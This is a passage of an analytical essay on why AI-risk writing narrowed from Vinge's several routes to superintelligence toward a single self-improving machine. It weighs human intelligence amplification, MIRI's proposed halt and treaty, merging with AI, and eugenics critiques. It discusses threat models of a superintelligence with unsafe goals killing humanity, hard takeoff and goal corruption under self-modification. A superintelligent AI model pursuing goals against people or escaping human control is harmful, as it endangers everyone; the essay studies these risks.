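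One of Vinge's informal reviewers objected that amplifying individual humans creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also noted that after millions of years of evolution in which losing could mean death, humans still see competition as deadly, although today the losers can often copy the winners' tricks or join their enterprises. He therefore thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core of "fang and talon".

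That comparison favours the machine only if its designers can choose its goals. Vinge did not ask here whether they could, a question that later became the central one in writing on AI risk. A machine with no aggression could still be dangerous, because people might be in the way of its goals.

In 2005 Vinge returned to the evolutionary objection, which he now credited to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis had said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed, except about the choice of Gannis. To reduce the danger, he suggested giving public research on amplification much more encouragement, since nobody could ban secret military research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it, because humanity as a whole was wiser than any small group. He did not mention that researchers in a secret programme can use everything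 public researchers publish without sharing their own work. Open research therefore limits a secret programme's lead without preventing it.

Vinge's other hope was for a soft takeoff, which he now described as taking years. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, whatever caused it. Amplification might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events and retain some control over them. By 2010 he was also judging amplification by how quickly it arrived. He did not think an extreme form would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but it could also come gradually.

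### The case for starting with people

Later writers have argued for amplified humans with more confidence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they suggest that smarter humans might solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for people. Their case for trusting such humans has three premises:

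- Amplified people start with human values.
- They change gradually, so that they and others can notice if something goes wrong.
- Other people can understand how they think and what they want.

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. This is true on average, but some humans are tyrants. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they reply that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that humans have a chance of telling who is actually kind. But many tyrants had enthusiastic supporters, which is not very encouraging. Still, even a tyrant usually wants subjects, so human values protect better against extinction than against oppression.

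In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Robin Hanson attacks the contrast between people and machines. He reads the book he is criticizing as arguing that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful. He objects that this would apply equally to any descendants changed by selection or culture, so people would have to fear their own great-grandchildren too. One reader replied that random changes to a blueprint will ruin an engine, but changes by a competent engineer may not. On this view, human values can survive a great deal of change if someone who holds them is guiding it.

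However, people who select for IQ leave other traits largely to chance. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, promotes genetic enhancement but has also collected the arguments against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The strength alone would be disastrous, but it would do little harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control. An amplified person could likewise keep ordinary human values but become dangerous because their abilities had outgrown their judgement.

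Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise people's intelligence slowly, and only to the level at which they could design a safe superintelligence. This avoids much of Vinge's worry about minds that grow until they have little in common with their former selves. But whether the change is gradual depends on the method. A genetically enhanced child is born with the new brain and never goes through a change that anyone could pause. The change happens between parent and child, and it could be very large. Benson-Tilsen writes that society might be worse at teaching such people its values, supporting them, and noticing when they were mistaken or lying.

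The wish to understand amplified people is in tension with the reason for amplifying them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers cannot leave alignment to an AI, partly because nobody could check whether its proposed solution was safe. Ordinary people might have the same trouble checking a human genius's solution. Shared human motives give them some reason to trust the genius's honesty, but they would also have to trust the genius to notice any mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently enhanced researchers to stop believing in clever ideas that do not work. That is a lot to expect from intelligence alone, since, as they point out, scientists often cling to pet theories until the evidence forces them to stop.

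### Who gets amplified

Supporters of amplification give two conflicting answers to Vinge's concern about a sinister elite. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of enhanced researchers, visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution, though they admit that it is reasonable to worry about such a team seizing power. Benson-Tilsen wants everyone to have access. He argues that moral majorities usually keep dangerous minorities in check, and that a technology available only to a few would help those few escape that control. He also considers it neither practical nor ethical to reserve amplification for the morally good.

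The selected team depends on somebody choosing its members well, while open access depends on most people being decent and able to restrain the rest. Open access seems safer in the long run, but it takes time to arrive. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes, and persuade everyone else to trust them.

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the anarchist writer William Gillis describes a faster version of the danger. He suggests that the first person to adopt an augmentation would be better placed to invent the next one. If that person were selfish, they might race past everyone else, and others would have little reason to expect that person's values to stay familiar. This is a serious objection to any powerful enhancement that works in adults, but a weaker one to embryo selection, because each step takes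 a generation.

The present worry is that genetic selection will favour the rich. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, parents in Silicon Valley were paying up to $50,000 for genetic tests of their embryos in 2025. Hank Greely, who directs a centre for law and the biosciences at Stanford, told the newspaper that many people fear a "genetically super caste", as Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* quotes him. He called it a great science-fiction plot. Such a caste is a long way off while gains are only a few IQ points, but the price shows that the rich would get the first large gains.

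In 1993 Vinge hoped for "benign treatment" of people who were not amplified, and in 2010 he suggested a practical reason for superhuman minds to provide it. He wrote that disasters can happen to anyone and that humans are "the all-purpose backup". But a backup population need not be very large, so this argument gives much more reason to preserve the species than to protect most of its members.

### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

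Many of the world's cleverest people already work on making AI more capable, and Benson-Tilsen takes seriously the objection that amplification could add to their number. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas on large computers, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Amplification would speed up Blue research most, because that research depends most on difficult ideas. Alignment also needs difficult ideas, but he thinks it would benefit less than AI development. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel and see what works, while alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments and must understand many earlier failures before they can contribute. Persuading governments to regulate AI depends more on time and legwork than on brilliance, so amplification might hardly speed it up.

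Even an equal boost to both fields would not help. Suppose, for illustration, that today's researchers need 60 years to solve alignment and 15 to build a superintelligence. If amplification triples the speed of both, the times become 20 years and 5, and the superintelligence still comes first. Alignment research would have to speed up more than four times as much as AI research to finish first.

A halt changes the result. Suppose that governments stop AI development for 40 years, and that after 25 of them amplified researchers join the work on alignment and triple its speed. By the end of the halt they have done

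25 + (3 × 15) = 70

years' worth of work at today's pace, more than the 60 they need. Without amplification they would have done only 40. In this example the halt and the amplification are both necessary.

But amplification could also weaken the halt. Governments can find a large data centre by its energy use, whereas Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Amplified people, being cleverer, would be best able to continue it in secret.

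Benson-Tilsen's main reply is a "reversal test", an argument taken from Bostrom. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level, so more intelligence probably helps. The first step is doubtful under his own assumption that any AGI built before someone solves alignment would kill everyone, because a population less able to build one might well live longer.

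He also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. The evidence so far is against this. As MIRI (2024) notes in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They evidently understood the danger, but their companies faced competition and kept building more powerful systems.

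A better reply is that amplification could weaken the motive for building AI. If many more brilliant people were curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less reason to risk building AI for its promised benefits. That may persuade the public, but a company that wants cheap labour it can copy would still prefer machines.

### Amplification as a remedy, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky once preferred AI to amplification because amplification was too slow, but he now wants to stop AI so that amplification has time to work. MIRI adopted the first part of this plan, stopping AI, as policy in 2023, when it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the subject far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes a halt that would last "for a very long time".

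The second half appears in the footnotes to MIRI's strategy update. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on brain emulation or human enhancement instead. He thought this would also help regulators, who would struggle to judge when AI had become safe enough to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end.

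This claim is much stronger than saying that alignment is slow work. MIRI based its pessimism partly on experience, since Soares had reported in 2020 that its main research push had largely failed. One reader of the strategy update objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. Their record is little evidence of what unenhanced humans could do in a century.

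The 2025 book proposes a strict halt. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research on more powerful AI techniques, a direct attempt to stop what Benson-Tilsen calls Blue research. In the supplement, they write that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. They say enhancement cannot run alongside AI development and is not a plan for surviving until 2028 or 2032. They see enhancement as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, and invite people who dislike it to support the shutdown anyway.

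MIRI has drafted a treaty to go with this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". It has fifteen articles, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the first is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vinge had argued that a ban merely lets someone else get the technology first. The draft partly addresses this objection by requiring members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against countries that don't join.

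Benson-Tilsen proposes the most ambitious enhancement. He spent seven years at MIRI working on alignment and concluded that he was not smart enough to solve it, as he told Mother Jones (2026). In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets the goal of creating many people who are seven standard deviations above average in ability. On the usual scale that is an IQ of about 205. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach it naturally, so a population more than a hundred times the present one would be needed to expect a single case. He compares several methods:

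| Method | What it might achieve | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Creating embryos with many favourable gene variants | The large gains he wants | Getting cells into the right state for healthy development; waiting for children to grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 2 or 3 standard deviations | Delivering the edits; damage to DNA; brains that have finished developing |
| Adding electronic links between parts of one brain | Possibly a major gain, with over a million connections | Implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
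| Linking two people's brains | Some of the benefit of thinking with two brains, with perhaps a hundredth of the connections | No clear reason to expect much better philosophical thinking |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | A mind without the size limit of a skull | Poor knowledge of slow processes in neurons; values may change; partial success could speed up AI |

He calls the embryo method "the way that will work", but his figures do not show that it can reach his goal of seven standard deviations. He relies on a genetic score that explains about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which gives a correlation of √0.12 ≈ 0.35, rounded down to a third. Raising an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations would then raise its expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Reaching seven would require raising the score by about 21 standard deviations, far beyond the score of any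 genome that researchers used to create the measure. A more predictive score would help, as would starting with very intelligent parents.

Benson-Tilsen thinks humanity may have some decades. In the discussion below his 2026 post, a participant who appears to be Benson-Tilsen estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the laboratory methods in five to ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another participant guessed that the whole process would take about 50 years and AGI 5 to 20. Benson-Tilsen's case, unlike that of Yudkowsky and Soares, does not depend on a complete halt. He argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first.

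A comment on *New cause area*, a March 2026 post, repeats his argument that getting enhancement ten years sooner would reduce the risk even on a horizon of 40 or 50 years. This is right, but the direct benefit is limited. If enhanced researchers are ready in 2060 instead of 2070, that helps mainly if dangerous AI would have arrived in between. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the earlier date can reduce the risk by at most about 10 percentage points, even if the researchers always succeed. AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes a long wait for dangerous AI look less likely, so the case for enhancement depends more on a halt to AI development than it did when he wrote his survey.

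The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* includes $2–4 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". That is at most a fiftieth of the estimate for developing the laboratory methods. Some parents have acted on the same idea privately. Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an early embryo-screening company, said that some of his clients want smarter children because "the smarter humans are the ones that make AI safe", according to The Daily Beast.

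### Merging with AI

Others would let AI development continue and join people to the machines. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen. As Mother Jones quotes him, people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) When Elon Musk presented Neuralink's work in 2019, he also described its long-term aim as a kind of symbiosis with AI.

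This proposal needs no treaty, which makes it attractive to anyone who thinks a halt is impossible. But interfaces that give people a real part in the machine's thinking would have to arrive before AI becomes dangerous. Present implants carry only a few bits of deliberate output per second. Benson-Tilsen doubts that more electrodes would be enough, because programmers do not know what a computer should do with brain signals to improve someone's thinking. He has more hope for links between brains, since neurons can already work with other neurons.

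Merging would not solve the alignment problem either. Connecting a machine with dangerous goals to a brain does not correct those goals, and might give the machine a new way to influence the person. If the machine is already safe, people don't need the merge for protection, though they might still want it to share the machine's abilities. The proposal works best for a powerful machine that has no goals of its own and takes them from its user. Vinge described such an arrangement in 2010, with the human part supplying the desires. It would make the user very powerful, which again raises the concern about a sinister elite.

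Less ambitious versions of this approach may help people understand or supervise AI without anyone merging with it. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, for example, has offered funding for brain-computer interfaces, approximate brain emulations and AI models that resemble the brain more closely.

Alexander Thomas, who wrote a book on the politics of transhumanism, sees the same motive behind building AI and enhancing humans. He told Mother Jones that both express "the rejection of limitation". The magazine also reports that several investors in embryo technology have invested heavily in AI and would lose a great deal if it slowed down. This is a good reason to distrust an investor who proposes enhancing humans instead of slowing AI down. It does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut down the AI companies first.

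### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which children are born. American authorities forcibly sterilised disabled people in the name of eugenics, and Nazi Germany used it to justify mass murder. Critics of many kinds see embryo selection for intelligence as a return to eugenics. *The New Allure of Positive Eugenics* (2025), published in The Washington Stand, makes this criticism from a religious conservative perspective.

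Supporters answer that those crimes were the work of states, while today's parents choose freely. That difference is important, but some supporters do want to change the population as a whole. In his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics", Jonathan Anomaly, the communications director of the embryo-screening company Herasight, worried that educated women were having too few children. Hsu described some of his clients as committed to a "long-term eugenics program". A plan to save the world through cleverer children also gives governments a reason to interfere with parents' choices, especially governments that believe a rival country is ahead.

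In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres instead criticizes the future that Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately want, in which "posthuman" successors replace *Homo sapiens*. Torres calls this digital eugenics, and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other. Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice people face. The quotation shows that "human values" can mean very different things, and that someone could sincerely hold them without thinking that the human species has to continue, though it does not show that enhanced researchers would be dangerous.

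Torres also wants to stop the race to superintelligence, but permanently, arguing that no one could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. MIRI thinks never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. Both could support the same treaty for decades and disagree only about whether it should ever end.

Consent is the most direct problem for the children. Benson-Tilsen lists it among the drawbacks of the embryo method, which he favours, and warns that parents might try to enlist enhanced children in their own causes. A child whose parents chose the embryo to help save the world would grow up under an unusual burden. The child might also prefer other work, such as music, and no acceptable version of the plan could prevent that.

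## Why the other routes fell away

Most of the narrowing happened early and involved very few people. Yudkowsky shifted his focus from brain surgery to AI between 1996 and 1998, Bostrom discussed only machines in 1998, and by 2010 the Singularity Institute was treating Vinge's singularity as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Asterisk's *a field guide to ai safety* places the early discussion in a few overlapping groups of futurists and credits Yudkowsky and his nonprofits with much of the work of the 1990s and 2000s. In a field this small, one person's reasons can set the direction, and the fact that two events happened around the same time is weaker evidence of a connection than it would be in a larger field.

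There are at least seven possible explanations, and several may be true together. They have different implications for when the narrowing began, which routes disappeared, and why other futurists kept writing about amplification.

| Explanation | When the narrowing should begin | Routes that should go | Why others would keep amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that redesigns itself improves fastest | When writers first compare the routes' speeds | Biology first, networks last | They expect slow progress from machines too |
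| A small team could write an AI | When somebody plans to build one | Networks and biology, which need crowds or clinics | They are forecasting, not building |
| Human-based minds need less new safety theory | When writers start to worry about a machine's goals, around 2001 | All human-based routes, but only from safety research | They think it safe |
| Mathematics suits a single agent with fixed goals | When mathematical work on goals begins, after 2001 | Any mind with changeable goals or members | They do not need proofs |
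| The institutions existed to work on AI | After 2000 | Whatever the institutions did not study | They work elsewhere |
| Vinge attached most of the danger to machines | From 1993 | Amplification, from writing about danger | They read him for the promise |
| Machine learning succeeded | After 2012 | Every route that lagged behind | They should lose interest as well |

### How fast each route can improve itself

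Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the feedback loop behind the argument from speed. Once programmers build an AI that is better than people at designing AI, every improvement it makes to itself also makes it a better designer.

Suppose a machine needs a month for each cycle of improvement and a biological programme needs 20 years, the time a child takes to grow up. Ten cycles take the machine ten months and the biological programme 200 years. In a single human generation, the machine gets through 240 cycles. If each cycle adds only 1 per cent to its ability, on whatever scale one chooses, the total gain is

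1.01²⁴⁰ ≈ 11

so each human generation would have to be eleven times as able as the last to keep up. Even if every generation were twice as able as its parents, which is far more than embryo selection offers, a machine could match that by improving 0.29 per cent a month.

In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski points out that such figures assume the machine can redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at a human pace. Present systems do have to relearn a great deal, but this does little to strengthen the case for the biological route. Even with year-long cycles, the machine would need to improve by only 3.5 per cent per cycle to double its ability in 20 years.

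The same arithmetic is a much weaker argument against interfaces and networks, which could also complete ten cycles of software upgrades in ten months. But the human part of each cycle does not get faster. If it takes up a fifth of a month-long cycle, the cycle can never be shorter than about six days, however fast the computers become. Speed is therefore a good reason to drop biology and a fair reason to expect interfaces and networks to fall behind eventually, but it doesn't show that they would be late in reaching the superhuman level.

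The dates fit this explanation well. Yudkowsky compared the cycles of enhancement and AI in September 1998, soon after he had changed his mind. Ten years later, in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he had considered both at the start of his career and chosen AI mainly because he did not expect useful enhancement to arrive in time. He feared that regulators would not approve experiments on people, and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their art.

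However, arriving late is different from improving slowly. In his timetable of 2000, Vinge gave headbands linking minds to computers the same date as AI, so lateness cannot be why he passed over interfaces.

Among those who kept amplification, Max More fits the expected pattern because he thought all the changes would be gradual. Kurzweil is an exception. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so he can hardly doubt that machines will improve quickly. He kept amplification because he thinks people can join the fast loop of improvement, whereas Yudkowsky thought they would be left behind.

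### A program that a few people could write

In late 1998 somebody on a mailing list suggested to Yudkowsky that a team was more likely to produce a superintelligence than he was. Yudkowsky told him not to be too sure. He found organisations harder to design than computer architectures, and thought setting them up took "a much larger and more secure power base". He expected a seed AI to be "a quick kill". If it proved impossible, he would fall back on better and better forms of enhancement, from collaborative filtering (software that recommends things by comparing many people's choices) to brain surgery.

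Practicality explains the loss of the network route, which speed does not. A few programmers can hope to write a program, but they cannot build a worldwide network of users by themselves, and brain surgery needs hospitals and patients. The Plan to Singularity reflects the same practical concern. Yudkowsky defined the singularity there as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, which is as broad as Vinge's definition, but his plan assumed a seed AI as its method.

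The Singularity Institute took over this aim. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first seed AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would require new insight more than better hardware. Yudkowsky made the preference for small projects explicit in the 2008 chapter, writing that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

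Forecasters such as Kurzweil and More didn't need a route that a small team could pursue in one office, so it makes sense that they kept the others. The hope that a small team with the right insight could succeed was largely mistaken, since the leading AI systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous computing budgets. But people held that belief when it could still influence which route they chose.

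### Safety theory and mathematics

Perhaps writers on AI risk neglected amplified humans because such humans would already have human motives and so pose fewer new problems. In that case, they should have kept recommending amplification while doing their own research on machines.

Bostrom wrote that there are "multiple paths to greater intelligence" and that human brain power is arguably the main limit on the development of civilisation. The institute's 2010 paper suggests that one route to safe AI might begin with emulations of particular people whose motives are already known.

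Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, by contrast, describes a person substantially smarter than human as a global catastrophic risk in their own right, since such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky also thought that designers could give a machine safety margins that evolution never gave the brain. He called enhancement a separate question and said he lacked the space to discuss it in detail. This looks like an ordinary division of labour, and it may explain much of the silence after 2001. It cannot explain the choice of AI in 1998, when Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to work out the right morals for itself.

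The possibility of mathematical proof gave safety researchers another reason to concentrate on machines. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his co-authors conceded that nobody can guarantee what an agent will achieve, but hoped to guarantee what it is trying to do. In their example, inspecting the program of the chess computer Deep Blue cannot show that it will beat Kasparov, but might show that it looks for winning positions and not losing ones. Because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, they thought it might be possible to prove that a machine would keep the same motives when it changed its own code.

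They imagined a million such changes in a row, none of which may go badly wrong. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals, and the chances are independent, the goals survive with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million to give a 99 per cent chance of survival. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, so they wanted proofs. Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a brain, an implant or a crowd.

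That is a strong reason to keep working on machines with explicit goals, but it came too late to be the original reason for choosing them. In 1998 Yudkowsky was advising programmers not to give an AI any fixed goals.

### Institutions, Vinge's own text and machine learning

The Singularity Institute was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but its description of the singularity covered more than AI. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reproduces a passage from the institute that lists enhancement of the human brain, direct links between brains and computers, and AI. The institute left out networks, but it still told the public about two routes that it did not pursue.

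Money doesn't explain why the narrowing began either. Yudkowsky chose AI before he founded an organisation to build it, and large donors mostly took up the subject later. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why it did not plan to recommend the institute, which had previously been outside the areas it looked at. Most of the large donors came after that. Once the institute had staff and supporters, changing direction would have been hard, so its existence probably helped to keep the focus narrow. The focus has since widened, and Soares and Yudkowsky, who now run the institute, favour human enhancement after a halt to AI.

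Vinge's essay may also have drawn attention away from the other routes. He discussed confinement, built-in rules and human extinction with machines in mind, and turned to amplification only afterwards, in a section titled "Other Paths to the Singularity". This makes AI sound like the main route. But some readers still took up the others. Max More took all four routes from the essay, and Yudkowsky was proposing brain surgery three years after it appeared.

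Writers on AI risk also had an older text that suited them better than Vinge's essay, because Good had written in 1965 about an ultraintelligent *machine*. The institute's 2010 paper and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* both start with Good, and Yudkowsky also turns to him near the beginning of his short introduction to the subject.

Machine learning succeeded much too late to have started the narrowing to AI. In 2012 a University of Toronto team that included Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, which started that decade's AI boom. By then, Yudkowsky had preferred AI for fourteen years. The boom is a much better explanation of how the narrow view spread. Until then, as Asterisk notes, hardly anyone outside the futurist groups was asking how to build powerful AI safely. Newcomers after that saw a technology that visibly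 worked and had little reason to ask about the other routes. Even so, not everyone abandoned amplification. Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* is subtitled "When We Merge with AI".

Speed and the hope that a small project could succeed are therefore the best explanations for the original choice. Yudkowsky gave both reasons at the time, and together they explain why biology and networks fell away. They explain less about interfaces, because his own timetable did not put AI ahead of them. It would be unwise to rely entirely on his account, because he was a programmer and people tend to find reasons why the work they enjoy is the most important.

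### Why one agent

A writer can accept the computer route without expecting a single superintelligence to win. In 1998, Sandberg and Hanson both took AI seriously but doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. The published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky has separate entries on whether progress would be local, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on local and distributed explosions. A single dominant agent is also conceivable on another route, for example an amplified person who keeps their methods secret. The single-agent picture therefore needs a separate explanation.

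A short improvement cycle helps produce a single winner, but it is not enough. Suppose two projects each improve by 10 per cent a month and one is three months ahead. The leader is 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times as capable, which is a useful advantage but not an overwhelming one. If both double their ability every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. A short cycle produces a single winner only when each cycle also brings a large gain and rivals cannot copy what the leader has learned.

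Yudkowsky assumed a single winner partly as a precaution. In the 2008 chapter, he described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for everyone depends on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself without help. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he also argued that anyone who prepared for one would lose little if it never came, while a plan for slow progress would fail completely if a jump occurred. This reasoning is sensible, but a theory of one machine's goals may be of little use if the danger comes from interactions among many machines.

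Mathematical convenience probably matters more here than it did in the choice of route, because a single utility function is easy to write down and reason about. But convenience did not force anyone to study agents one at a time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out their theory of utility in a book about games, which involve several players with different aims. Their theory does assume that the players stay the same from beginning to end. It fits a world of competing machines quite well, but not minds that merge and divide, which Vinge considered the most important feature of strong superhumanity.

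### How later writers remember Vinge

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) traces present fears of extinction to Vinge's 1983 *Omni* column. He quotes Vinge's phrase "intelligences greater than our own" and takes it to mean a superintelligent AI that exceeds people at every cognitive task. Vinge does not mention machines in that phrase, and he said in the same column that the technical process was not important.

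Klainerman compares building a self-improving AI with making a living cell from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have failed to do in seventy years of trying. He thinks what Vinge forecast would be harder still, because it requires an entirely new system with no known counterpart in nature. This is a fair challenge to the computer route, though AI's recent progress makes it less persuasive. It does not apply to amplification, which Vinge thought easier because it starts with a brain that already works.

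Bariiev (2025) gives nearly the opposite account in *The Singularity Warfare*, a paper on the future of war. He writes that Vinge proposed intelligence amplification as an alternative that would reduce the risks and would not require "pure artificial intelligence", and he dates the 1993 essay to 1983. Vinge had hoped to find a safer approach in amplification, but he ended the discussion by admitting that he had not found one. He also said explicitly that he did not want AI research to be ignored or to receive less money.

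A distinction in Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) helps explain how two readers could understand Vinge's essay so differently. Eden separates a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which writers often present as a catastrophe, from a singularity of amplified humans, which they usually present as a triumph. He thinks using one word for both has caused endless confusion, and he leaves open which will come first ("AI or IA?"). An earlier book on the singularity that he co-edited makes the same division. Its part on risk covers artificial superintelligence and friendly AI, and a separate part covers human enhancement.

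This explains much of the narrowing without assuming that anyone rejected the other routes. Somebody who collects writing about danger will mostly find writing about machines. But the division is too neat, because Eden himself warns that any superintelligence, artificial or "posthuman", might be fatally indifferent to ordinary people. He also describes Vinge as expecting machines that design better machines, although Vinge had put the two singularities in one essay.

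Critics of the movement also use the narrow meaning. In a Truthdig article, Torres defines the singularity as the moment when computers become more intelligent than humanity, in a sentence about what Yudkowsky predicted in 1996, though Yudkowsky was still interested in improving brains that year. The fuller version survives mainly in reference works. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* lists genetic engineering, drugs, brain-computer interfaces and other means of amplification, and repeats the argument that a singularity would be prevented only if every path failed. It adds that seed AI is the most popular option.

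### What the history of an idea can show

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres draw the harshest conclusion from this history in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that optimism about AI, and the kind of transhumanism it supports, owe less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a second wave of eugenics.

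Eugenic ideas don't easily explain the narrowing. If they had determined which routes survived, the biological route should have lasted longest, but it was among the first to go. Gebru and Torres could reply that builders of AI are pursuing the same ideal of a superior being by other means. That would help explain why anyone wanted a superintelligence, but not why they chose machines over the other routes.

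An idea's origin does not make it false. It can, however, reduce the weight that other people should give to the bare fact that somebody believes it. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers would favour the computer route 90 per cent of the time if it really were the fastest, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who began with even odds and then learned that the programmers favoured it should raise the probability only to

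0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

Their preference provides almost no evidence, but their arguments don't depend on it. Anyone can check that a machine with monthly cycles completes 240 of them in the 20 years a child takes to grow up.

Fisher and Severini are more cautious than Gebru and Torres. They say they want to show how much has to be true for the belief that AI will transform society to hold, not to discredit it. They argue that the debate depends on philosophical views about history and technological change rather than on technical facts, and they want philosophers of history and science and political theorists to take part. They also warn that the belief can help make itself true. People who think powerful AI is inevitable have a reason to race to build it, and their race makes it more likely. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, for instance, both endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a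 warning about AI, and both have since led companies that build AI.

This makes the success of AI somewhat weaker evidence that the early writers judged correctly. But they deserve only limited credit for that success. Hinton had been working on neural networks long before anyone founded an institute for the singularity, and the 2012 advance would probably have happened without one.

Defenders of the narrowing can argue that it was right. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers "No". It compares amplified people to cyborg horses meant to compete with the Model T. Even with a head start of two to twenty years, nobody could have built such horses with the technology of 1908. It adds that if scientists began to learn how to load knowledge directly into a brain, AI researchers might use the unfinished discovery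 first. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to pursue amplification, but to produce people who could help it find a way out, not to compete with AI.

The record supports those who expected AI to come before human enhancement. AI has advanced enormously, while implants still only restore lost abilities and embryo selection offers a few IQ points. Their reasons have held up less well than their conclusion. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a detailed understanding of intelligence to lead to AI before it led to upgraded brains, but developers built capable AI without that understanding. The comparison with horses also assumes a race between people and machines, so it has little bearing on a network that includes both.

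Bostrom used surveys of experts on human-level machine intelligence to judge when superintelligence might arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and that only 31 per cent of those invited to the more recent survey replied. They suspect that the respondents already took the idea of powerful AI more seriously than their colleagues did. A better sample would improve the estimate for AI, but it still could not show whether another route might arrive sooner, because the surveys asked only about machines.

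The early writers gave reasons for passing over biology, and calculations support those reasons. They gave much less reasoning that can be checked about networks of people and machines. Yudkowsky counted collaborative filtering among his fallbacks in 1998, the institute's 2004 list left networks out, and in 2014 Bostrom treated the most powerful version of such networks as a form of AI.
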